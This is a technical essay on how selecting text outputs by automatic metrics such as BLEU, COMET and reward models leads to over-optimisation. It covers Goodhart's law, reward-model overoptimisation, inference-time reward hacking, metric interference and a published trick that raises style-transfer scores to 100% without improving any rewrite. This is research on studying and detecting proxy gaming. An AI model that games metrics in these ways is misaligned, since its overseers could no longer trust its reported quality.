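Suppose that 5% of the samples for a sentence are copies of it, and so fail to change its style. The other 95% have BLEU scores around 20, with a standard deviation of 10, and succeed 95% of the time regardless of overlap. The correlation between overlap and success is −0.61, entirely because of the copies. The table compares the success rate estimated from this correlation with the true rate, which follows from the chance that the pool contains a copy.

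| Candidates | Estimate from the correlation | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 72% | 77% |
| 16 | 58% | 42% |
| 100 | 45% | under 1% |

The estimate overstates the damage for a small pool, which often contains no copy, and greatly understates it for a large pool, which almost always contains one. Someone who measured the correlation on ordinary outputs and found less damage than expected with four candidates might then conclude that a hundred would be acceptable.

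Without smoothing, many loose rewrites get a BLEU score of exactly zero, so the scores bunch at the bottom of the scale as well. A correlation treats the difference between 0 and 20 the same as the difference between 80 and 100, although only a score of 100 guarantees that the model has changed nothing.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. Two, causal and adversarial, involve intervening in a system or dealing with someone who games the measure. The other two, regressional and extremal, need only selection, which is all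 the overlap rule does.

The regressional form arises when a proxy metric equals the goal plus random noise. The candidate with the highest score probably has a high value of the goal, but it probably also has favourable noise, so its true quality is likely to be lower than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that only an exact metric avoids this. The effect is fairly harmless, because in the normal model with a positive correlation, a larger pool still improves the goal, though by less than it improves the score.

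In the extremal form, very high scores occur under conditions unlike those where people observed the link between score and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds above the speed it was designed for, so its readings might predict storm damage well on ordinary days but badly in a hurricane. They call this a change in regime. The link sometimes differs at the extreme, but in other cases a simplified formula fitted to ordinary cases was never accurate there.

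Overlap selection seems to involve both forms when the goal is fidelity or overall quality. Among loose rewrites, more overlap may mean fewer invented details, though the relationship is very noisy. A copy of the source gets the highest overlap score and keeps every detail, but only because it changes nothing. If style strength correlates negatively with overlap even among ordinary outputs, selection has no useful relationship to break for that goal.

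### How often large errors occur

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage depends heavily on how often the proxy metric is wrong by a very large amount. In their basic model, the metric is the goal plus an independent error. They keep only the highest-scoring fraction of candidates and calculate how the goal changes as that fraction shrinks.

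| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | Average goal as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to its starting level |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Log-normal | Rises, falls and rises again |

The first three rows come from proofs. The last comes from numerical calculations, which the researchers treat with caution. They use the term "weak Goodhart's law" when selection stops helping and "strong Goodhart's law" when it does harm.

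Very large errors are far more common under a power law than under a normal distribution. When the goal can't exceed 1, nearly all of an enormous score must come from error. Keeping only candidates with enormous scores therefore selects for error and almost not at all for the goal, so the average goal value returns to what it was without selection. As it does, the correlation between score and goal among the remaining candidates can become negative.

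This may be hard to predict from the overall correlation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on selection from their power-law results. If the metric's correlation with the goal is $\rho$, keeping a fraction of the candidates smaller than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive. The limit is close to half of the candidates for a correlation of 0.9, and 14% for 0.99. Keeping one candidate in sixteen would require a correlation of about 0.998. No fidelity measure in the studies described earlier correlates nearly that well with human ratings.

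The limit doesn't apply directly to BLEU, because a score between 0 and 100 can't have arbitrarily large errors. But copies of the source can have a similar effect. If 5% of candidates are copies that score 100 but are worthless as style transfers, a large enough pool will nearly always have one at the top of its ranking.

BLEU's errors also depend on the goal, because it most overrates the outputs that have changed least. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) extend the theory to errors of this kind. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, selection still improves the goal without limit, which they call the benign case. They also construct an example in which a low value of the goal makes a large error more likely. There, hard selection drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when extreme errors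 are rarer. The effect of selection therefore depends on which candidates have large errors as well as on how common those errors are.

### How far selection moves the output

Researchers often describe the strength of selection by how different the selected outputs are from ordinary ones, and not by the number of candidates. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model produces output $y$ for a given source, and $\pi_n(y)$ the probability that best-of-n selection returns it, then

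$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_n(y)\log\frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

The divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero if selection changes nothing, and it grows as selection favours outputs the model rarely produces.

For best-of-n there is a simple formula that does not depend on the score. Give each output a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's outputs that score lower. If every single output is rare and there are no ties, the rank of an ordinary output is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The highest of $n$ ranks is below $u$ only if all $n$ are, which has probability $u^n$, so the density of the selected rank is $nu^{n-1}$. The average of $\log u$ under this density is $-1/n$, which gives

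$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With sixteen candidates, the divergence is 1.84 nats, about the same as discarding the lowest-scoring 84% of a model's outputs and drawing one at random from the rest. It grows slowly, reaching 3.62 nats with a hundred candidates. Half of the selected outputs rank in the model's top 4.2% by score with sixteen candidates, and in the top 0.7% with a hundred.

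*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In its simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As $n$ grows, selection returns the higher-scoring output almost every time, and the divergence approaches $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the value given by the formula grows without limit.

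The formula is accurate when each output is rare enough that the pool is unlikely to contain duplicates. This assumption is reasonable for long answers but poor for short rewrites, and the formula is least accurate when the highest-scoring output is also a likely one, as an unchanged copy can be. A tighter bound from the same paper limits the divergence for sixteen candidates to 1.82 nats if 5% of the samples are copies and to 1.18 nats if 30% are.

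A smaller divergence does not mean less harm. If 30% of the model's candidates for such a sentence are copies, the rule would return a copy 99.7% of the time. The divergence is smaller in this case because the model was already copying so often. A low divergence offers little reassurance when the unwanted behaviour was common from the start, though researchers often treat it as reassuring because the output stays close to that of a model they trust.

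The divergence also puts only loose limits on the change in quality. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard inequality to show that selection cannot raise a quality with a fixed maximum by more than that maximum times $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. The same limit applies to losses. For style accuracy, it is 31 points with two candidates and 96 points with sixteen, while LaMDA's losses with sixteen were 12 to 38 points.

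Beirami and colleagues also give an upper limit of $n/(n+1)$ on the chance that the output selected from $n$ candidates outscores a fresh sample. The limit is 94% for sixteen candidates and 99% for a hundred, so going from sixteen to a hundred raises it by only about five percentage points.

### Reward models and the rise and fall of quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provided the foundational measurements of over-optimisation in language models. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges, because asking people to judge thousands of selected outputs would have been too expensive. The gold model labelled which output was better in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs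 and used them as proxy metrics.

The researchers then sampled many answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest proxy score, and checked what score the gold model gave it. As $n$ increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, even though the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $R$ is the improvement over an unselected answer and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The researchers settled on this curve using pools of up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on pools of up to 60,000, about 10 nats from the original model. It continued to fit.

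The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$, quality declines slowly as candidates are added. If it peaked at sixteen candidates, for example, it would take about 4,200 to lose the whole gain.

Gao and colleagues link $\alpha$ to the regressional form of Goodhart's law. It is smaller than the corresponding slope of the proxy score because selection partly favors noise in the score. They attribute $\beta$, and hence the eventual fall, mostly to the extremal form. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

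Larger proxies had a lower $\beta$, so quality fell less at high $n$. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. When a language model with 6 billion parameters wrote the answers, they were better before selection and improved less from it than those from a model with 1.2 billion, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

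These findings apply only partly to word overlap. BLEU is a fixed formula, so training on more data can't make it more robust. A reward model is also trained to agree with the goal, and starts out positively correlated with it. Overlap probably has no such advantage for style, which may be why LaMDA's accuracy fell so much at 1.84 nats, a modest distance by the standards of the reward-model experiment. The gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for people. Any faults it shares with the proxies would go unnoticed, and the researchers say their setting leaves out the gap between the labels and what people really want.

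Later work supports the general pattern. According to Aminian and colleagues, Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that best-of-n selection over-optimises when $n$ is large and the error in the reward model is fixed. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with other models and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell, and in others the proxy matched the gold model so poorly that it was best not to select.

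### Four patterns as the pool grows

Khalaf and colleagues also explain why the rise and fall is so common. Their argument uses the same ranks as the KL formula. Let $q(u)$ be the average true quality of outputs at rank $u$ on the proxy metric. The expected quality after selection is

$$Q(n)=\int_0^1 q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $nu^{n-1}$ shifts towards the top of the ranking. According to their theorem, $Q(n)$ then either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once, depending on whether quality rises or falls with rank at each end of the ranking.

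| Quality at the bottom of the ranking | Quality at the top | Their name for the pattern | Result as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Monotonic improvement | Gets better throughout |
| Rising | Falling | Reward hacking | Gets better, then worse |
| Falling | Rising | Reward grokking | Gets worse, then better |
| Falling | Falling | Immediate decline | Gets worse throughout |

The theorem is stated too broadly, for any true quality with an upper and lower limit. If $q(u)=u-1.82u^2+0.97u^3$, quality rises at both ends of the ranking, so the table predicts steady improvement. But $Q(n)$ is 0.136 for one candidate, 0.145 for two, 0.138 for eight and 0.148 for a hundred. It rises, falls and rises again, as in the log-normal case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed. The claim holds if $q(u)$ changes direction at most once.

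Even then, the turning point may lie below $n=1$, in which case selecting by the metric lowers the expected true score as soon as there are two candidates. This can happen even if true scores rise with the metric among the lowest-ranked candidates, because best-of-n selection gives those candidates little weight. Khalaf and colleagues therefore recommend using a sample of true scores to locate the peak, and they built an algorithm called HedgeTune to do this.

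### Which pattern fits overlap selection

Placing overlap selection in this table is an interpretation, because none of the style-transfer studies measured how style or quality varies with overlap rank within a pool. Style strength, considered alone, probably belongs under immediate decline, because each changed word tends to lower the overlap. LaMDA's losses in all six settings are consistent with this, but also with a small rise followed by a larger fall.

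If the model has some chance of copying each sentence, every average score approaches that of the copy baseline as $n$ grows. On Yelp, this would lower style accuracy towards the 2.4% that Pang measured for copies. Reference-BLEU could end up higher or lower than it started, depending on the task. For formality, it might well rise at first, as the rule selects small, careful edits, and then fall as it selects more copies.

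A combined quality that counts both style and fidelity probably follows the reward-hacking pattern. In a pool of loose rewrites, choosing a closer one may remove invented details at little cost to style. Once copies or half-finished edits start winning, quality falls. A simplified example shows how early the turn can come. Suppose that quality rises evenly with overlap rank, from 0 for the loosest rewrite to nearly 1 for the closest successful one, but that a share $p$ of samples are copies, with the highest rank and a quality of zero. Then

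$$Q(n)=\frac{n}{n+1}\,(1-p)^{n+1}.$$

The fraction $n/(n+1)$ is the gain from closer rewrites, and the power of $1-p$ is the loss from copies.

| Candidates | Quality with 1% copies | Quality with 5% copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

The best number of candidates is close to $1/\sqrt{p}-\tfrac12$, which is between nine and ten when 1% of candidates are copies and about four when 5% are. Sixteen candidates are still much better than one at 1%, but worse than one at 5%. The decline after the peak is also faster than the curve from Gao and colleagues would suggest. At 5%, the whole gain disappears at about fourteen candidates, whereas their curve with a peak at four would put that point at about 34. The example favors the overlap rule because it assumes that closeness improves every rewrite except a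 copy.

The pattern could differ for other tasks. In grammar correction, a larger pool can't hurt the results for sentences that are already correct, but for sentences with errors, quality is more likely to rise and then fall as the pool grows. A test set contains both kinds, and even if each sentence's curve changes direction only once, the average may do so several times. A smooth average can also hide sentences for which selection made the output worse as soon as a second candidate was added.

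Measuring the actual curve would take no extra sampling. Gao and colleagues estimated the result for every smaller $n$ from a single large pool, and the same approach works for rewrites. If a pool of $N$ candidates is sorted from least to most overlap, the candidate in position $k$ is the closest in a random subset of $n$ with probability

$$\binom{k-1}{n-1}\bigg/\binom{N}{n}.$$

Weighting each candidate's style and fidelity scores by this probability gives the expected result for that $n$. Reif and colleagues sampled sixteen outputs per sentence, which would be enough to plot the curve from one candidate to sixteen.

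## When the metric that selects also judges

A metric's score is good evidence about an output only if the score played no part in choosing that output. If someone samples sixteen rewrites, keeps the one with the highest source-BLEU and then reports its source-BLEU, the number will be high whether or not overlap has anything to do with quality. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference. They write an ordinary evaluation as $M(x,h(x),r)$, where the metric $M$ scores the output $h(x)$ using the source $x$ and a reference $r$. Under interference it becomes

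$$M\big(x,\;h(x;M'),\;r\big),$$

where $M'$ is a metric that helped to determine the output. $M'$ can be $M$ itself or a different metric that makes some of the same errors.

Interference is direct when a metric chooses among finished outputs, as in best-of-n selection, and indirect when it shapes the model, for example by filtering its training data.

Reif and colleagues selected outputs by source-BLEU but reported reference-BLEU, which avoids the most obvious form of interference. But human writers keep much of the source's wording in their references, so a phrase copied from the source often raises both scores. Part of the dialogue model's rise in reference-BLEU from 10.4 to 40.6 is therefore an artefact of the selection rule. The fall in style accuracy is better evidence, because the classifier was not used to choose the outputs.

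The published scores don't show how large the artefact is, but one could measure it by separating the reference n-grams that also occur in the source from those that are new. The human rewrite of the complaint about Joe's has nine 4-grams, of which six also occur in the source and three contain the new word "better". An unchanged copy of the source matches those six, but only an output that is at least partly rewritten can match the other three, and source-BLEU gives no credit for them. A score based only on new n-grams would therefore be a fairer test of the overlap rule, although it would still penalise good rewrites that use different words from the reference.

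### How to reach 100% accuracy

Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019), in *Style Transfer for Texts*, showed that the usual scores can be a poor measure of success at the task. They took the outputs of their own sentiment-transfer systems on Yelp and raised the scores without improving any of the rewrites. Their procedure needs a style classifier and works on a batch of reviews.

1. Run the system on the batch and classify every output.
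2. Pick out the outputs that the classifier assigns to the wrong style.
3. For each of these, search the batch for sentences that do have the right style, and find the one with the highest BLEU against the failed output's source.
4. Return a duplicate of that sentence in place of the failed output.

The replacement belongs to a different review. Suppose the source is "my husband and i had the salmon and it was dry", and the system fails to make it positive. If the batch contains "my husband and i had the tacos and they were great", the procedure might return that sentence instead. The classifier would accept it, and it has a source-BLEU of 48.0, even though it praises a dish the reviewer never ordered.

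Tikhonov and colleagues divided the failed outputs into ten equal groups and replaced one group at a time. Accuracy rose to 100%, source-BLEU stayed within the system's margin of error, and BLEU against human rewrites (reference-BLEU) rose. All four systems they tried behaved similarly. The margin of error was wide, since retraining the same system from scratch could change BLEU by up to 8 points and accuracy by up to 5, so a small loss of overlap could have gone unnoticed. Reference-BLEU probably rose because the references resemble the sources, which also helps the overlap rule.

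The researchers still recommended adding BLEU against human rewrites to the usual two scores, though they acknowledged that it can be manipulated too. Ordinary best-of-n selection is less damaging than their procedure because every candidate is at least an attempt to rewrite the right sentence. But if a selection rule uses both a classifier and source-BLEU, high scores on those two measures can't show whether the rewrites are good.

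### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

The best measurements of interference come from machine translation, where researchers often select outputs by minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. This method compares each candidate with the other candidates instead of with the source. Given a pool $C$ and a similarity metric $u$, it returns

$$\hat{y}=\underset{y\in C}{\arg\max}\;\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y'\in C}u(y,y').$$

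The other candidates, called pseudo-references, stand in for the unknown correct translation. "Risk" in the method's name is a decision theory term for expected loss. If the samples represent the plausible translations, the candidate most similar to them on average has the lowest expected loss. Suppose candidates A and B have a similarity of 60, A and C of 50, and B and C of 20. Leaving out each candidate's comparison with itself, the averages are 55 for A, 40 for B and 35 for C, so the method returns A. In a pool of style-transfer rewrites, the method would choose an unchanged copy only if the other candidates also stayed close to the source.

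Pombal and colleagues tested MBR with Tower-v2-7B, a translation model with 7 billion parameters. The model generated 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English sentence in a standard 2023 test set. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The table shows the results of selecting candidates with each of four metrics. COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations.

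| Selected by | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (greedy) | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| BLEU | 44.34 | 42.99 | 87.17 | 72.79 |
| chrF | 43.97 | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

Selecting by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered BLEU by 4.25. By the usual rule of thumb, a COMET gap that large means people would prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that the rule overstates the improvement in this case because it assumes no interference.

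Selecting by BLEU didn't even raise BLEU. This can happen because MBR maximises similarity to the other samples, while the evaluation compares the result with a human translation. Twenty samples may be too few to stand in for that translation. With 50 candidates, selecting by BLEU did raise BLEU, to 45.49. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) kept 256 candidates for English-to-German translation and varied only the number of pseudo-references, the samples each candidate is compared with. Selecting by BLEU gave a BLEU of 21.5 with 4 pseudo-references, 23.5 with 32 and 24.1 with 256, compared with 23.2 without MBR. The overlap rule in style transfer avoids this problem because the source is available, so the rule can maximise source-BLEU exactly.

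A rise in the selecting metric can reflect real improvement. When Soetedjo and colleagues selected by chrF with 256 pseudo-references, chrF rose by 2.0 points and the other five metrics rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Some of the improvement was probably real, but the chrF gain overstated it.

Language models used as judges cause the same problem. Pombal and colleagues selected Chinese-to-English translations with Prometheus 2, an open model trained to grade text. The average Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Selection by InstructScore, another judge, had a similar effect. Each judge's selections also got slightly better scores from the other judge, so if COMET and chrF were accurate, the agreement between the judges was misleading.

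Indirect interference was milder. The researchers trained a small model on 80,000 sentence pairs chosen from 10 million, either at random or by one of three metrics. For English-to-Chinese translation, each metric scored the model trained on its own selection highest. But in most cases the other metrics also scored the models trained on filtered data above the one trained on random data.

### Why a second metric may not help

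The usual precaution is to select with one metric and evaluate with another. Whether it works depends on what the two have in common. Suppose that metric A's score is the sum of three independent parts: true quality $Q$, an error $S$ that it shares with metric B, and an error of its own:

$$A=Q+S+E_A,\qquad B=Q+S+E_B.$$

If every part follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then A has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3}$. Choosing the best of sixteen candidates by A raises A by $1.77\sqrt{3}$, or about 3.06. The three parts contribute equally to this rise, so true quality improves by 1.02. B contains two of these parts, so it rises by 2.04, twice the true improvement. A metric that shared none of A's errors would rise by 1.02, matching the true improvement.

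In this example A and B have a correlation of 0.67. But a correlation doesn't show whether two metrics agree because both track quality or because both make the same mistakes. In the results from Pombal and colleagues, COMET had a correlation of 0.67 with chrF and only 0.56 with COMETKiwi, a related neural metric that needs no reference. Yet when translations were selected with COMET, COMETKiwi scores rose and chrF scores fell. The two neural metrics were trained in similar ways on similar data, so they may well share errors that chrF doesn't have.

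The distortion also appears in individual sentences. When Pombal and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter model with the 7-billion one, both without selection, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of sentences. When they compared the small model with and without selection by COMET, agreement fell to about 63%, and in about a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. Selection by BLEURT distorted COMET similarly but less strongly. They found the same kind of distortion when they compared COMET with human scores for translations from a 2024 competition.

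Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had people judge the selected translations. They sampled 128 candidates per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, and raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Selection by a single neural metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding. One such metric, MetricX-QE, scores translations without a reference. Across fourteen language pairs, the translations it selected had better average scores than greedy translations on six other neural metrics, but the human raters judged them worse.

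The raters' notes suggest a reason. In one Chinese passage, a seller says that an item hasn't been sent yet and can go out in the afternoon. Two of the metrics selected a fluent but inaccurate translation, in which the seller says they "don't have it in stock yet". Kovacs and colleagues suggest that older translation systems gained from selection mainly because it made their output more fluent. Newer models are already fluent, so the metrics' mistakes about accuracy matter more. Only one person rated each translation, so the results for individual language pairs are less certain.

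BLEU can't settle the matter either, since it penalises any departure from the reference's wording. Selecting with COMET lowered BLEU from 44.46 to 40.21, which shows that the metrics disagree, but the translations didn't necessarily get worse.

### Selecting with several metrics

Kovacs and colleagues had more success with an ensemble of metrics. They ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. A bad translation can then win only if several metrics score it too highly. The inaccurate translation about the seller's stock scored poorly on COMET and a version of COMETKiwi, so the ensembles chose other candidates. The best ensemble combined neural metrics with BLEU, chrF and other overlap measures. Human raters judged it significantly better than greedy decoding overall, and it did best in five of the six language pairs.

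An ensemble makes selection more reliable but leaves fewer metrics for evaluation, because every metric in it has influenced the output. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) found a similar effect with summaries. Its selection score gave most of the weight to MBR and the rest to a measure of factual accuracy. Adding that measure, even with the smaller weight, made the combined score correlate more strongly with it.

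Soetedjo and colleagues tried to correct a single metric instead. MBR produces a table of scores comparing every candidate with every pseudo-reference. They used singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a table into patterns ordered by strength, and kept only the strongest one to three. They assumed that the strong patterns reflect real agreement among the candidates and the weak ones are noise. For BLEURT, keeping one pattern lowered the BLEURT score by about a point but improved the average of the other metrics. For BLEU it didn't help, perhaps because matches between short word sequences have no dominant pattern. They did not use human ratings, so the gains on the other metrics could be partly due to errors the metrics share.

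### Correcting the score afterwards

Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust, which corrects the score of the metric used to select outputs, such as COMET for translations, without changing the outputs themselves.

1. Collect translations from a system that did not use COMET for selection.
2. Score them with COMET and with several other metrics.
3. Train a model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores.
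4. Score the selected translations with the other metrics, and report the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

If selection raises COMET but leaves the other metrics unchanged, the prediction stays low. The predictor is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many simple decision trees. It doesn't need human ratings.

The researchers tested it on eleven language pairs from the 2024 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Automatic metrics had ranked one entry, a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET for MBR, first in all eleven, but human raters had not. The table shows each method's soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how closely its comparisons between this entry and other systems matched the human ones, taking into account how confident each comparison is. A perfect match scores 1. AutoRank is the competition organisers' method of averaging several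 metrics.

| Method | All systems | Strongest systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MintAdjust has the highest figure in both columns, but its lead over uncorrected COMET is negligible in the first and small in the second. A version trained on all the other systems' translations, using only metrics that need a reference, reached 0.8656. The researchers found this combination by trying many on the same test data, so it may do less well on other data. The metrics MintAdjust relies on may also share some of COMET's errors. When Pombal and colleagues used only overlap metrics as inputs, shared errors were less likely, but accuracy fell to 0.6074 because those metrics carry too little information about quality.

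The same approach could correct reference-BLEU after selection by source-BLEU. A model trained on ordinary outputs would predict reference-BLEU from measures such as BLEURT and the style classifier's probability. The translation results suggest that the correction would be modest.

### Using selection to find a metric's blind spots

Interference can also be useful. If a metric overrates a certain kind of error, selecting by that metric will make the error more common, and a researcher can find it by reading the selected outputs. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) did this with COMET in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. For translation between German and English, they sampled 100 candidates per sentence and compared the ones that different metrics selected. COMET's choices included a sentence that said a musician left his band in 1980 instead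 of 1970, and another that misspelt the name of Algeria's president.

They then counted number errors across the whole test set and checked them by hand. About 4.4% of numbers were wrong when they used BLEU to select the output, and 4.6% with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. The error rate was 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with a 2021 version.

To check whether COMET was at fault, Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to correct translations and measured how much the score fell. Changing a number lowered it by 0.037 on average, changing a name by 0.068, and changing an ordinary noun in the same ways by 0.232. The gap remained when they compared the sentences with human references instead of samples, so poor samples alone did not explain it. BLEU and chrF++ were more sensitive to changes in numbers and names than in nouns.

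This weakness was not easy to fix. The researchers retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples in which they had altered numbers or names and lowered the scores. Selection with the retrained model made fewer such errors, but in most comparisons it still did worse than selection by BLEU or chrF++.

The overlap rule can test source-BLEU in the same way. Reading a few dozen selected rewrites next to randomly chosen ones would reveal copies and half-finished edits sooner than more automatic scores would.

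### Separate evaluators and human ratings

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) designed their study, *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, to account for interference. They generated up to 1,024 translations per sentence with Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. They used a 2022 version of COMETKiwi only to select translations and evaluated the results with other metrics. For English to Japanese, four bilingual annotators also rated 50 passages per model. The table gives their average ratings. For comparison, the human reference translations scored 73.5.

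| Model size (parameters) | One sample | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Selection by a single neural metric improved every model, which seems to contradict the human ratings that Kovacs and colleagues collected. The baselines may explain much of the difference. Tan and colleagues compared the selected translation with one random sample, drawn at a temperature of 1, while Kovacs and colleagues compared theirs with greedy decoding, which avoids many bad samples without any selection. The smaller Qwen models also had more room for improvement. The LaMDA experiment also used a random sample as its baseline, so the overlap rule might have looked worse against greedy decoding.

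Most of this improvement would not have shown up in BLEU. On English to Chinese, which has no human ratings, choosing the best of 1,024 candidates raised the smallest model's BLEU from 30.4 to 31.7 and left the largest model's at 40.6. The neural metrics rose for both models.

On English to Icelandic, however, BLEU and chrF++ were better warning signs. The models wrote poor Icelandic and sometimes switched to Chinese. For one sentence about prison oversight, COMETKiwi's score rose from 0.30 for a single sample to 0.80 for the highest-scoring of 1,024, but that translation was almost entirely in Chinese. The other neural metrics also rose steadily as the pool grew, even though they weren't used for selection, while BLEU and chrF++ fell for every model except the largest. Word overlap can therefore be more useful for checking outputs selected by another metric than for selecting them.

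Human ratings avoid most of these problems, but automatic scores can influence which systems receive them. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use metrics to select outputs. The organisers had included a language-model judge to reduce this bias, but some teams had trained their systems on that judge. The official ranking relies on human evaluation, but with 36 teams, the organisers could evaluate only about 18 systems per language pair. They used the automatic scores to choose which ones, and for the remaining systems the automatic ranking is final.

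## Selection rules that weigh style and fidelity together

The overlap rule does not measure style. Other rules add a style score, but they combine it with fidelity in different ways, and each fails differently.

A small constructed example shows how the rules differ. A model has produced five candidates for a formal version of "hey can you send me the report by friday because i need it". Source-BLEU is calculated without smoothing. The similarity and style scores are invented, but they are plausible for a neural similarity measure and a style classifier.

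| Candidate | Text | Source-BLEU | Similarity | Style probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | the source, unchanged | 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Small edit | "hello can you send me the report by friday because i need it" | 91.2 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Good edit | "could you please send me the report by friday because i need it" | 75.4 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Wrong day | "could you please send me the report by monday because i need it" | 49.7 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
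| Free rewrite | "i would be grateful to receive the report by friday" | 20.6 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Most users would probably want the good edit. The overlap rule returns the copy, and without the copy it would return the small edit.

### Multiplying similarity, style and fluency

Suzgun and colleagues proposed a rule called Prompt-and-Rerank, which multiplies three scores. They derived it from probability theory. Let $x$ be a source in style $s_1$ and $y$ a candidate meant to be in style $s_2$. The best candidate is the one with the highest probability given the source and both styles:

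$$p(y\mid x,s_1,s_2)=\frac{p(x,s_1,y,s_2)}{p(x,s_1,s_2)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Splitting the numerator into conditional probabilities gives

$$p(y\mid x,s_1,s_2)\;\propto\; p(x,s_1\mid y,s_2)\;\,p(s_2\mid y)\;\,p(y).$$

The first factor is high when the source is easy to guess from the candidate, so it serves as a proxy for similarity. The other two are the probability that the candidate is in the target style and the probability of the candidate text on its own, which is a proxy for fluency.

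Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, so the method uses substitutes. BERTScore replaces the first factor. For style, the method gives RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, the
 words "The following text is", then a blank, then the candidate. It then compares the probabilities of the two style names in the blank. If RoBERTa gave "positive" 0.06 and "negative" 0.02, the style probability would be 0.06/0.08, or 0.75. This needs no labelled examples, but each style must have a name that is a single word in RoBERTa's vocabulary. GPT-2-Large supplies the probability of the text.

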